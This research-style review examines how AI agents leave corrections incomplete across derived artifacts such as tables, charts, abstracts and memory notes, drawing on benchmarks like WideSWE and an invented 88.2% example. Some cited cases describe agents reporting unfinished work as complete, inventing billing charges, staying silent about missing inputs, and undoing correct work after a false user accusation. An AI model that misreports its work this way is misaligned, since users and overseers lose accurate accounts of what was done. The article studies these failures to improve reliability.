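# Incomplete Self-Correction Across Derived Artifacts Produced by AI Agents

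## What makes a correction incomplete

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools to edit files, search and run programs. As it works, it produces artifacts, which are things that other people read or other programs run. Examples include a spreadsheet, a chart, an email, a line of metadata, or a note that the agent writes for its own later use. Many are derived artifacts, which take their content from other artifacts by copying, calculation, summary or judgement. A chart derives from the numbers plotted in it, and the caption under the chart probably derives from the chart.

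A fact may turn out to be wrong after an agent has used it in several places. Any passage, field or file whose correctness depends on that fact is a dependent. If the agent corrects a number in a table but forgets the chart that plots it, the chart is stale, meaning that it still reflects the state before the correction and is now wrong. A partial correction fixes the error in at least one place but leaves at least one dependent stale. Propagation is the work of carrying the correction to every dependent that must change.

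A partial correction can look complete. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) had agents carry out whole professional projects, from first brief to final handover, with simulated clients sending comments along the way. In a financial due diligence project, new feedback changed a payment from 4,841.5 to 4,249.2 (in units of 10,000 yuan). The agent, running on GLM 5.2, entered the right amount in the workbook's change note but left the old amount in the capital-expenditure schedule, and the calculation continued to use it. Anyone who read only the change note would have thought the correction was complete.

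A source of truth is the artifact used to settle a fact when several artifacts disagree, such as when one workbook contains two different amounts for the same item. A source of truth can itself be wrong. Designating it only establishes where a correction must begin and which files must then be updated to match.

### An example: 88.2% that should be 80.0%

In an invented example, an agent tests a new method on 500 questions and reports 441 correct answers, or 88.2%, against 84% for an older baseline. It writes up the result in a small project. It later finds that the scoring counted 41 blank answers as correct. Without them, the method has 400 correct answers, or 80.0%, so it trails the baseline by 4 points instead of leading by 4.2.

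By now the error sits in eight places. Two other items look as if they contain the error and do not.

| Place | What it contains | How it depends on the score | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| results.csv | One row per question, with 41 blanks marked correct | Source of truth | 41 rows marked wrong |
| metrics.json, a small file for other programs | 0.882 | Calculated value | 0.800 |
| A field in the dataset card, the page that describes a published dataset | 0.882 | Exact copy | 0.800 |
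| README table, the method's own row | 88.2% | Reformatted copy | 80.0% |
| Abstract | "nearly nine in ten" | Paraphrase | "four in five" |
| Conclusion | "beats the baseline" | Verdict | "falls short of the baseline" |
| Chart image | A bar taller than the baseline's | Generated file | A new image with a shorter bar |
| The agent's memory note | The method scored 88.2% and won | Stored memory | A note with 80.0% and the loss |
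| README table, another system's row | A genuine 88.2% | None | No change |
| Changelog, a dated entry | The score first reported was 88.2% | None: a record of the past | No change |

The changelog entry is an exception because it accurately records what the agent reported that day, even though the score was wrong. Changing it to 80.0% would make the record false.

### Kinds of dependence

The error spread from the rows of results.csv to seven other places. Each depends on those rows in a different way, so a search that finds one can easily miss another.

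Exact copies are the easiest to find. A text search for "0.882" finds the number in both metrics.json and the dataset card, but misses the README table, where it appears as a percentage. Calculated values can be even harder to find. The 0.882 in metrics.json is 441 divided by 500, and if the agent had also written "a lead of 4.2 points" somewhere, that phrase would contain neither the old count nor the old percentage.

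Sentences that paraphrase a number are harder to find because they don't contain it. For *EditPropBench*, Kruthof (2026) built synthetic research manuscripts in which one fact changes, such as the size of a dataset from 215 documents to 80. Searching for "215" finds the sentences that repeat it but misses one that describes the dataset as "neither tiny nor sprawling", which is now also wrong. Kruthof sorts dependent sentences into four types: those that state the number, those that use a standard label such as "medium-scale", those that use looser wording from a small set of phrases, and those with no fixed wording. Using a language model as a classifier, Kruthof found qualitative claims that depend on a number in 74 of 199 recent papers that present datasets or benchmarks.

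A verdict depends on how the fact compares with something else, so it may or may not need to change when the fact is corrected. At 80.0%, "beats the baseline" is false. Had the true score been 425 of 500, or 85.0%, every copy of the number would have needed correcting, but the verdict could have stayed. Other verdicts may also depend on the first one. If someone decides to publish the method because it "beats the baseline", the decision need not mention any score, and as *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026), a survey, notes, an agent that uses one conclusion to reach another may leave no record of that step. A similar error occurred in an audit project in DeliverBench. After review, the agent stated in its summary that nobody had verified the completeness of the records under audit, but still claimed a complete sample in its detailed workpaper for the same control.

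A program drew the chart from the data in results.csv, so correcting that file does not change the chart until somebody runs the program again. A text search will not find the old value in the chart, because it appears as the height of a bar in an image.

Stored memory is the easiest dependent to overlook because it often lies outside the project folder. It can also affect the widest range of work, since the agent may consult it in tasks unrelated to the original files. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated supply-chain assistant some false source facts, let it store conclusions, then corrected the facts. The assistant answered 90.7% of later questions correctly with an outdated conclusion still in memory, compared with 99.6% when that conclusion was removed. Telling the agent about the mistake in conversation is a weak substitute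 for editing the note. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests agents that save a user's claims in their notes. For one agent, retracting a claim in conversation lowered later failures on related tasks only from 36.3% to 33.6%, and editing the notes directly worked better.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) puts the general point compactly: the thing to repair is "a derivation relation, not one storage location".

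### Older forms of the problem

This problem predates AI. Database designers call its simplest form an update anomaly, which IBM's *What is database normalization?* describes as a value changing in one location of a database but not in the others that also store it. *A Simple Guide to Five Normal Forms in Relational Database Theory* (Kent, 1983) gives the example of an inventory in which each record lists a part, a warehouse, a quantity and the warehouse's address. If a warehouse stocks a thousand parts, its address appears in a thousand records. Normalization fixes this by storing each warehouse's address once, in a separate table that the other records refer to.

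Kent acknowledges that the formal theory recognizes a dependency only when the copies are spelled identically. Suppose three brothers' records all include their father's address, but one has "123 Main St., New York" and another has "123 Main Street, NYC". A designer can see that this invites update anomalies, but formally there is no violation. The classical rules therefore cover only exact copies, not a restatement like "nearly nine in ten".

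In software engineering, *Impact Analysis* (Arnold and Bohner, 1993) defines impact analysis as identifying the potential consequences of a change, or "identifying what to modify to accomplish a change". It traces the related term "ripple effect", a small change that affects many other parts of a system, to a 1974 publication. Its framework distinguishes the starting set of objects that a change seems to affect at first, the estimated set that the analysis produces, and the actual set that people end up modifying. If the estimated set is far larger than the starting set, people do a lot of needless checking. It is worse if the actual set is larger than the estimated set, because then the analysis was not a reliable guide to the scope of the change.

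In this scheme, the starting set for the invented example is results.csv. An agent that then searches the project folder for "88.2%" adds the method's row in the README, the other system's row, and the changelog to its estimate. Only one of these three places needs to change, and the search misses six others that do.

Incomplete self-correction resembles configuration drift, a slower problem familiar to system administrators, in which the actual state of a set of machines moves away from their declared state.

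### Two obligations and three measures

A complete correction must update every dependent item that needs to change and leave everything else alone. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) states both requirements for office documents and gives the example of a request to correct one state's electricity total for one month. The workbook lists 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, but the authoritative records imply 20,075,477. The correction must update the workbook, a chart in the meeting slides and the conclusions that depend on the total, without changing the raw source records or the totals for other states and months.

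Protected content is content that a correction must leave unchanged, and changing it during a correction is over-editing. In practice, the obligation to update dependents conflicts with the obligation to preserve protected content. An agent can avoid all over-editing by changing almost nothing, and it can catch nearly every dependent by rewriting the whole project, at the risk of damaging whatever was right. An agent could therefore easily score well on a measure of only one obligation without making a useful correction.

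Three measures cover the ground. Let R be the set of places that must change and P the set of protected items:

- share of required updates made = places in R correctly updated ÷ all places in R
- share of protected items damaged = items in P damaged ÷ all items in P
- completion = 1 if every place in R is correct and no item in P is damaged, and otherwise 0

Kruthof calls the two shares Edit-Ripple Adherence and Collateral Damage Rate. He scores the directly edited sentences separately, so that a system gets no credit for propagation just for making the edits it was told to make. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) measures the proportion of cases in which the revised file exactly matches the reference answer, and sorts the failures into misses, unnecessary edits and wrong values. A wrong value is an edit in the right place with the wrong content, as if the agent had changed 88.2% to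 80.2%.

In the example, R contains eight places that need updating and P contains two protected items. Suppose the agent re-marks the 41 rows, recalculates metrics.json, and then replaces "88.2%" with "80.0%" throughout the project folder. It has made three of the eight required updates (37.5%) and damaged both protected items (100%). A more careful agent that misses only its own memory note makes seven of the eight updates (87.5%) and damages neither protected item (0%). Completion is 0 for both agents, even though the second did far better work.

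Wu and Wu checked their scoring on 50 simple files that each contained the right correction plus one unrelated change. The files averaged 90 points out of 100, but the strict test rejected all 50. Someone who relies on the rest of such a file would want it rejected. But Wu and Wu also warn that an all-or-nothing score gives the same zero to very different results. On their hardest tasks, all three products they tried scored only zeros on that measure, so the shares are needed to distinguish nearly correct results from much worse ones.

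The word "correctly" matters in these definitions because files can agree with one another and still be wrong. Before the agent found the blanks, all eight places agreed but were wrong. Liu et al. and Wu and Wu both note, about their own scoring, that several files can consistently repeat one bad value.

### What sets a correction off

An agent may notice its own error, a user may point it out, or a test may expose it. In the example, the agent might find the blanks while rereading its results, or a user might write that blanks should not count. An automated test might also fail because the scoring program gives points for a blank answer.

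How much the agent knows at the start depends very much on how the error comes to light. A user who asks for a correction has at least told the agent that something is wrong, and often supplies the new value. A failing test also shows that something is wrong, but only in the behaviour it checks, so a test of the scoring program doesn't check the wording of the abstract. An agent that finds the error unaided has to establish the right value, work out how far the wrong one has spread, and decide to reopen work it had called finished.

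Most of the evidence concerns corrections that are given to the model. Kruthof, Kikuta, and Wu and Wu all begin with an instruction to change something. In DeliverBench, the corrections come from client feedback. Chae and colleagues made 6 of 24 source facts false and replaced each with the truth 20 steps after it arrived. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) attaches an explicit correction to the result of one of the agent's tool calls, usually before the agent has committed to any action, so there is often nothing to undo. Such experiments can show how completely a correction is carried through once it has started, but not how often an agent would have started one on its own.

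A user can also be mistaken. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies how agents respond to false accusations about correct work. In one task, the agent had correctly removed nine stray system files from a project, and the user then claimed that the files encoded the order of some preview images. Qwen-3.8-Max checked the evidence, left the files deleted and asked for proof, while GPT-5.6-Sol restored all nine. When the accusation is false, the disputed work is protected content, and changing it causes the damage.

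In this literature, tests are used more often to judge a repair than to prompt one. Wu and Wu point to SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, which uses some tests that fail before the repair and must pass after it, and others that pass before the repair and must still pass afterward. These two kinds of test closely match the two obligations.

Errors that agents find by themselves are the least documented. *Organon* (2026), which describes an agent that revises its own search programs for scientific problems, reports at least one such correction in every run. In one case, the agent found that an estimator had been counting cached measurements as new samples. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) observe in *SecondChance* that most tests of error recovery insert the error artificially. They instead start from errors that agents actually made and vary the help given: none, a notice that something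 went wrong, the location of the error, or guidance on repairing it. But in most of their runs, one model continues from another model's history, which is not quite the same as catching its own error.

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by agents that operate a desktop computer, then restarted each agent partway through its own failed run without any hint. Depending on the model, the agents flagged the error in only 19.8% to 37.7% of these restarts. Noticing an error was also not enough to fix it fully. In one run, an agent reviewing subscriptions skipped seven real payment profiles and made up the charges. About 50 steps later, the invented charges were in both a saved memo and a draft post. Editing only the post would leave the memo wrong and the true billing records unread. Hu and colleagues call this "symptom patching". In 67% of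 the recovery attempts that spanned several applications, the agent never went back to the application where the error began.

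## Why agents stop before the correction is finished

An agent can leave a correction unfinished for different reasons. It may never learn that a dependent artifact exists, or it may know but fail to update it, or update it with the wrong content. At any stage, it may also take a passing test as proof that the correction is complete. The remedy depends on the reason. For example, better search doesn't help an agent that found a stale chart and then forgot about it.

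### One change, several repositories

The most detailed evidence comes from software. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses 120 tasks, half bug fixes and half new features, drawn from real changes that each required edits in two or three repositories. (A repository holds a project's files and their history.) The agent received one request and a workspace that usually included some repositories needing no change, and it had to work out which ones to edit. A task counted as solved only if every repository that needed changing passed all its hidden tests, including those checking that nothing else had broken.

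The seven configurations tested each combined a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. The best configuration solved 42.50% of the tasks and the worst solved 10.83%. Yet the best one fully fixed at least one repository in 83.33% of tasks. In 48 of its 69 failures, at least one repository passed all its tests of the new behaviour while another did not, much like a partial correction.

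Two authors then read the failed runs and sorted each into one of three categories. They agreed on 91.2% of the runs before discussing the rest. The last three columns of the table give shares of each configuration's failures.

| Model and scaffold | Tasks solved | Missed a necessary change | Recognized the work, did not deliver it | Edited every repository, still failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Codex CLI | 42.50% | 37.68% | 2.90% | 59.42% |
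| Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Code | 37.50% | 21.33% | 5.33% | 73.33% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 35.00% | 25.64% | 6.41% | 67.95% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Code | 32.50% | 30.86% | 1.23% | 67.90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 26.67% | 30.68% | 7.95% | 61.36% |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 20.00% | 30.21% | 9.38% | 60.42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Code | 10.83% | 37.38% | 52.34% | 10.28% |

The last column includes every failure in which the agent made substantive changes in all the required repositories, even if it overlooked a file inside one of them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 edited both Cargo and Rust, two linked programming tools, but didn't update a startup script that needed the same change. That would be a miss if each dependent were counted individually, so the table understates how often agents overlook something. The published shares aren't enough to work out by how much.

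All these tasks also start from someone else's request rather than a mistake the agent noticed. The bug fixes are the closest to corrections, and Qwen 3.8 Max solved the most of them, 48.33%.

### Dependents the agent never identifies

One WideSWE task called for the same new policy in the Go, Python and Ruby libraries from Sentry, a company that makes error-monitoring software. The agent, GPT-5.6-sol in Codex CLI, said "The target is the Go SDK" and changed only that library. The Go library passed all 14 tests of the new behaviour, while Python passed none of its 22 and Ruby none of its 13. The agent had read the Python code, but only as a reference for its work on Go, which shows that an agent can read a dependent without recognizing it as one.

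An agent can also examine a dependent and wrongly decide that it needs no change. In a task on Swagger, a set of tools for documenting web services, the agent concluded that the underlying library already handled lists correctly and fixed only the user interface. The library still mishandled lists when other programs called it in the usual way. In the 88.2% example, the equivalent mistake would be to read "nearly nine in ten" in the abstract and decide that it could stay.

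### Work the agent recognizes and leaves undone

Sometimes the agent's notes show that it knew what remained. In a task on the game engine Godot, GPT-5.6-sol wrote that the fault was in the code that called a certain function. It then added the function to a second repository and never changed the calling code. In another task, it recognized that two interface component libraries needed repair, fixed one, resolved a problem with that library's tests, and ended the run without returning to the other.

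For most models this is the rarest kind of failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the exception, with 56 of its 107 failures in this category. In 46 of the 56 it never got beyond investigating, planning or preparing, and in the other 10 it started on some repositories and left known work undone in others. One task required a client program to compress its messages and a server to accept them. Gemini planned both changes, made 113 more calls to read or search files, and implemented neither. Claude Opus 5 completed both changes with the same scaffold.

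In 85.98% of Gemini's unsolved tasks, no repository passed all the tests of the new behaviour, so most of its failures were not partial corrections. Users are perhaps more likely to notice these failures, because nothing works, than failures in which half the project looks finished.

### The right place, the wrong content

Another Sentry task was to add a setting that could be either a positive whole number or empty. DeepSeek V4 Pro edited all three repositories that needed the change, but in one of them its code accepted only whole numbers and rejected an empty setting. The agent reported the task as complete.

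The edited places can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In a third Sentry task, one program had to send another a structured description of an error, with separate fields for its type and source. GPT-5.6-sol made both programs use plain text instead. The sender and receiver matched, and 18 of the agent's local tests passed, but the receiver failed five of its six hidden tests because the request had specified the structured form.

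### Would one repository at a time help?

Wang and colleagues tested whether splitting a large job into smaller ones improves results, as it might if agents lose track of large jobs. They used their best configuration on 89 tasks whose wording suited both arrangements. The agent solved 36 tasks when it worked on all the repositories together and 32 when it had a separate run for each repository, even though the separate runs made about three times as many requests to the model. Twelve tasks succeeded only in the joint runs and eight only in the separate ones.

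Separate runs raised the number of solved bug fixes from 10 to 13 of 29 but lowered the number of solved features from 26 to 19 of 60. The difference of three bug fixes is too small to be reliable.

The joint runs failed on 73 repositories. Separate runs fixed 12 of the 20 that the agent had not touched, but only 5 of the 53 that it had edited. Working separately thus seems to help much more with missed repositories than with faulty edits, though the two groups contain different tasks. Separate runs also give the agent extra information, since placing it in a repository tells it that something there needs to change. In practice, someone would first need a list of the dependents.

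Working separately can also hide facts that the agent needs. In a task on Ansible, a tool for managing computers, one program had to read records that another program stored. The agent working jointly looked up the second program's table and field names. When it worked separately, it guessed them, choosing the wrong table and the field "started" instead of "started_at".

### Passing tests and tidy diffs

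A passing test can be stale. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a program changes and its tests must change too. In one example, a change to a program that tidies web pages altered where the program put line breaks. One test removed all line breaks before comparing the results, so it kept passing but no longer checked the formatting it was meant to check.

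Shang and colleagues gave seven agent configurations 314 tasks of this kind and scored how well they identified the tests that needed work. The F1 score combines the share of flagged tests that needed work with the share of tests needing work that the agent flagged. It averaged 59.9% for tests that now failed and 35.8% for stale tests that still passed. The agents had been told that passing tests were not enough. Shang and colleagues attribute the gap to a habit of running the tests, waiting for a failure and fixing it, which gives the agent no reason to open a file that causes no failure. The same habit gives it no reason to open a stale abstract or README.

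Tests that the agent picks or writes itself are not much safer. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examined the first passing test in 893 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, with its thinking mode off. In 52% of the runs, the agent had picked the right part of the test suite, but 28% of the repairs in those runs still failed the hidden tests. A test can also be based on the same misunderstanding as the edit. In a case from *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark on removing obsolete code, an agent deleted a component that the program still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that the component was gone. That test passed, but an existing one began to fail.

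Agents sometimes keep working after the first good result. In one scaffold, the model that Yang and colleagues studied ran about 18 more commands after its first passing test, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. In 80% to 87% of those runs, it submitted the edits it already had when that test passed. The extra work was more useful in a different scaffold, where it repaired 24 failing solutions and broke 3 working ones. Longer runs also carry some risk, and *Termination Lag* (2026) cites research in which agents wrote a correct fix and lost it through later edits. An agent can evidently spend a long time rechecking the places it has already changed, so telling it to keep going will probably do little to help it find a forgotten dependent unless the instruction also directs it to places it hasn't checked.

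A diff, the list of lines that an edit added and removed, can mislead in the same way, because a stale sentence in a file the agent didn't touch never appears in it. *Partial-fix-propagation*, a note on a personal website, describes a project in which an earlier change had moved two files to a new style of logging. About 50 neighbouring modules still used the old style, with more than 1,000 calls left to convert. The note also asserts that human developers naturally look for other instances of a fault and that AI does not, but it offers no data comparing them.

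### How often human developers miss something

People are probably not so thorough. Ramadhanty, Pârtachi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes* that developers miss related changes 45.7% of the time. They studied 17 Apache Software Foundation projects, whose bug tracker sometimes records that one piece of work broke another. They used those records to match 2,428 fixes to the earlier changes that had caused the bugs. They called an earlier change incomplete if it had left alone a file that existed at the time and that the fix later touched, which was true in 1,109 cases.

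The figure is therefore a share of only those changes that had already caused a known bug. Harmless changes never entered the sample, so the rate across all changes could be far lower. A fix may also touch an extra file for reasons other than an oversight, such as the developer choosing to solve the problem somewhere else. Ramadhanty and colleagues argue that the true rate is probably higher, because developers who record such links tend to be the experienced ones. That argument concerns which developers are in the sample and doesn't account for the missing harmless changes.

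The size of the omissions is perhaps more useful to know than their frequency. Developers missed a single file in 49.5% of the incomplete changes and five or fewer in 89.4%. Methods that predict missed files from a project's history could have suggested many of these files.

The gap between 45.7% and the 57.5% of WideSWE tasks that the best configuration failed is not evidence that people are slightly better, because neither study gave developers and agents the same changes to make. The Apache changes were selected because something broke. The WideSWE tasks all required work across several repositories, and were selected because people had already completed that work.

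### Correcting one's own output

Self-correction has the added difficulty that the error is the agent's own. Before 2025, most research on self-correction had a model criticize its own answer and try again. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) recounts that the results were poor unless something outside the model indicated which answers were right, and that researchers attributed this to models' difficulty detecting and locating errors. Two methods from that period, Reflexion and ExpeL, have an agent learn from its earlier attempts. In tests reported by *Agent-Reflex* (2026), both did worse on the longest tasks than the same model without them. *Agent-Reflex* suggests that when a tool returns a well-formed but wrong result, the agent sees nothing that contradicts its failed plan, so its self-criticism tends to repeat the plan. This explanation also fits partial corrections well.

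Tsui wanted to separate errors a model cannot recognize from errors it could recognize but lets pass. The experiment put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, let the model continue, and measured how often it reached the right final answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's ÷ accuracy when the error is the user's)

On one set of maths problems, for example, a small Llama model that Tsui had retrained on examples of errors and their corrections was right 55.6% of the time after a user's error and 36.3% after its own, a blind spot of 34.7%. Before the retraining, its blind spot was 97.1%. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models evidently had an ability to correct themselves that they were not using. Tsui attributes the blind spot to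 training data that contain few examples of anyone correcting a mistake. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) adds that the methods known to reduce the blind spot do not formally explain why producing an error would suppress its detection.

The 64.5% figure does not carry over to today's agents. All 14 models tested lacked extended reasoning, and models that reason at length before answering showed little or no blind spot. The errors were also planted. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. That is a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch, and they may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. *ReflectPO* (2026) offers some evidence of a similar gap in agents, citing a benchmark in which they were worse at detecting and recovering from their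 own errors than at recognizing external ones.

Of the studies covered here, *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of natural errors in multi-step tasks. Duan and colleagues identified 1,403 errors in recordings of agents using websites and desktop programs, and the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. This recovery rate is much higher than the rate at which Hu and colleagues' agents flagged their errors, but the two aren't directly comparable because Hu and colleagues restarted only failed runs, while Duan and colleagues included successful ones.

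The results on finishing the whole task are less encouraging. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6% where they recovered from none, and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. The tasks in the last group may well have been harder to begin with, since an agent can recover from only some of its errors if it made at least two. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that partial recovery has no benefit.

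Agents that leave an error uncorrected often had the evidence they needed to notice it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information. Because every run had failed, these figures cannot show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

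*BenchTrace* (2026) tests whether agents can reflect on a past failure and then avoid repeating it. Nearly all the agents detected the failure, but detecting it did not predict whether they avoided it next time. Agents that located the faulty step without understanding it did slightly worse later, if anything. Later performance clearly improved only when the agent detected, located and correctly diagnosed the failure.

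None of this work measures whether agents also correct the copies of an error. Tsui's models had one error in one answer, with no chart or memory note depending on it. Duan and colleagues counted an error as recovered once the agent had removed it or the obstacle it caused, for example by typing a city into the right box after typing it into the wrong one. They did not check whether other files had inherited the mistake. An agent could therefore score perfectly on either measure and still leave the error in work derived from it.

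### How small misses add up

Even a reliable agent will often leave something stale if there are enough places to update. Suppose it updates each of n dependents correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n are right is then pⁿ. With ten dependents, that is about 60% if p = 0.95 and about 90% if p = 0.99. To get all ten right 95% of the time, the agent would need a p of about 0.995.

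*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to give the task length at which the chance of finishing without an error falls to s, which is ln(s) ÷ ln(p). At s = 0.5, this is about 14 dependents for p = 0.95 and about 69 for p = 0.99, so a small gain in reliability allows a much longer task. This version also assumes that the agent never goes back to repair an earlier miss.

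The 60% figure assumes that updates fail independently, which is only an approximation, and dropping that assumption can change the result considerably. If each of ten updates has a 5% chance of going wrong, all ten are right 95% of the time when the misses always occur together, but only 50% of the time when no two ever occur in the same correction. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that calculations of this kind are accurate only if the errors are independent.

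Missed corrections probably cluster. An agent that never searches the project will miss several dependents for the same reason, and one that reruns the script behind five charts will probably get all five right or all five wrong. WideSWE allows a rough check. On tasks with two repositories, the best configuration fixed 63.08% of the individual repositories. If each repository were fixed independently, it would have fixed both in 39.8% of tasks, but it did so in 43.0%. On tasks with three repositories, it fixed 66.67% individually and all three in 38.5% of tasks, compared with 29.6% expected under independence. Both differences suggest clustering, though there were only 13 three-repository tasks, and some tasks are easier throughout, which could produce the same pattern.

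The probability of getting each step right may also change as the agent works. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and altered the history so that some of their earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models became at later turns, and this happened in larger models too. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect.

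Some dependents are harder to update than others. Suppose the agent must update eight places, as in the invented example, and updates each of seven correctly with probability 0.99 but the paraphrase in the abstract with probability only 0.6. If the updates are independent, it gets all eight right about 56% of the time. Making the seven easy updates perfect would raise that only to 60%, while raising the paraphrase's probability to 0.9 would bring it to about 84%.

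## Finding every place that depends on the wrong fact

After correcting results.csv in the 88.2% example, an agent still has seven stale dependents to find, and no single method is likely to find them all. The table lists seven kinds of search in a sensible order, starting with the quick and exact ones. It assumes that scripts produce metrics.json and the chart from results.csv, and that the first four searches cover only the project folder, which doesn't contain the agent's memory note. The entries follow from how each method works and are not experimental results.

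| Search | Stale dependents it should find | What it misses | False leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The literal text "88.2%" | README row | The other six | The other system's row, the changelog entry |
| Other forms of the value, such as "0.882" and "88.2" | README row, metrics.json, dataset card | Abstract, conclusion, chart, memory note | The same two |
| Program references to results.csv | metrics.json, chart | Everything that no script produces | None |
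| Search by meaning, for claims about the method's performance | Abstract, conclusion, probably the README row | Chart, memory note, probably the bare numbers in metrics.json and the dataset card | Probably the same two |
| A dependency graph | Every dependent whose link is in the graph | Every dependent whose link is not | Few, if the links are accurate |
| Files that changed together in the past | Perhaps metrics.json and the README | New files, the memory note | The changelog, which many commits touch |
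| The conversation in which the agent did the work | The memory note and anything else the agent wrote there | Work by other people or in other sessions | Drafts that the agent has since replaced |

### Searching for the value

Coding agents often search files with commands such as grep, which prints every line containing a given piece of text. According to *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026), this approach matches names exactly, so an agent can follow a reference from one file to the next. But the agent has to read through a lot of raw output, which takes up space in its context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at one time.

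Plain text search is hard to beat for locating code. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) compared Codex, which relied on grep, with LocAgent, which navigated a graph of the program, on software repair tasks. Codex found the right code in 83.2% of cases and LocAgent in 59.5%. Codex sometimes failed because it stopped at a line that called a function and never reached the function itself.

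This kind of search works well for code because a function usually has one name, and a program that misspells it won't work. The same result can appear as many different numbers, so besides "88.2%", the agent in the example should look for 0.882, 88.2 without the percent sign, the rounded forms 88% and 0.88, the count of 441, the error rate of 11.8%, the 59 wrong answers and the lead of 4.2 points. It has to work these out from the old value, so it should write that value down before overwriting it. Short patterns can also match unrelated text, and a search for "441" may well match question number 441 in results.csv.

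### Following program references

A script that reads a data file normally contains the file's name, so an agent can search the project for "results.csv" to find the scripts that read it, and then check which files those scripts write. In the example, the agent can find the chart this way.

In a larger project, the agent can use a map of such references that a tool prepared in advance. *How Should Agents See Code?* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of map with Claude Code, running on the small model Haiku 4.5, and compared each with the agent's ordinary file search. One map showed which definitions each file contains, another which functions call which, and a third which files import which. A fourth indexed the comments and documentation in the code, and the fifth combined the other four.

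For each of 152 Linux kernel bug reports, the agent had to name up to ten files likely to contain the bug. Its list included the right file 71.7% of the time with ordinary search and 75.7% to 82.9% of the time with a map. Maps made little difference to the success rate on 253 tasks from another benchmark, where the agent also had to repair the code. It solved 49.0% of these tasks without a map and 44.3% to 50.6% with one, though it used 17% to 26% fewer tokens with a map. Maps seem to help most when finding the right place is the hard part of the task.

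A dependency map helps most when a file needs changing but shares no words with the request. Paipuru (2026) built ten such tasks in *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*. In one, the request is to add a logging parameter to a class called BaseRepository. A second file, database.py, must also change because it creates objects of that class, but nothing in the request points to it. Claude Code opened 76.2% of the necessary files on these tasks with its usual tools, and 78.2% when the prompt also listed the files that best matched the request's keywords. With access to a graph of imports, inheritance and object creation, it opened 99.4%.

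These figures overstate the graph's advantage. Paipuru selected the ten tasks because only structural links lead to the missing files, and all 30 tasks in the full test come from one application of about 3,500 lines. An agent got credit for opening a file, regardless of what it did there. On tasks where keywords were enough, the keyword list led the agent to 100% of the necessary files, compared with 88.9% in the runs that offered the graph.

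Agents may also ignore a graph they are told to use. Claude Code never used the graph in 58% of the runs that offered it, despite an instruction to do so. It opened 99.5% of the necessary files when it used the graph and 80.2% when it did not, but 31 of the 37 runs that used the graph were on the ten hidden-dependency tasks, so this comparison is mostly between different kinds of task. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* reports a similar pattern from a 20-task pilot, in which the agent usually kept to grep.

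A map of program references contains only the links that can be read from the code. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, point out that tests and rules written in prose can tie together files that share no import. They built tasks in which three files depend on one random value, which the agent can learn only by finding the file that contains it. They also tried to measure how well an agent had prepared for an edit by checking how many of the file's import neighbours it had recently read. A file with no such neighbours gets a perfect score by default, so an agent would count as fully prepared to edit the README, the dataset card or the abstract without having read anything else. On real repositories, the measure separated successful runs from failed ones no better than chance.

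An agent that can't find what it needs may not say so. When Mohammadi and colleagues withheld every value the edits required, Claude Opus reported the problem in all eight runs, while GPT-5 in Codex CLI never reported it in its eight runs and produced a wrong result each time. So when an agent reports no problem, a user can't assume that its search succeeded.

### Claims that never mention the number

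Semantic search looks for passages close in meaning to a query. A model turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the search returns the passages whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. A query about how the method compares with the baseline should return the conclusion and the abstract, even though neither contains "88.2". But it would probably also return a description of the baseline that needs no change, because two passages can share a topic without one depending on the other. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* adds that approximate matching is a poor fit for following one exact dependency.

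If a document is short enough, a model can read all of it. EditPropBench, Kruthof's benchmark of synthetic manuscripts, tests how well that works. A program writes each manuscript from a graph of facts that records which sentences depend on each one, and GPT-5-mini then rewords the sentences to sound more natural. The system under test receives the manuscript and an instruction to change one fact. The benchmark has 122 such items, built from 89 manuscripts. In each item, between 10 and 21 sentences must change as a result, with a mean of 15.6.

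In the item that changes 215 documents to 80, the collection's description depends on the count and changes from "medium-scale" to "small-scale". The manuscript also describes a setup "spanning a few hundred items", which is false for 80 documents.

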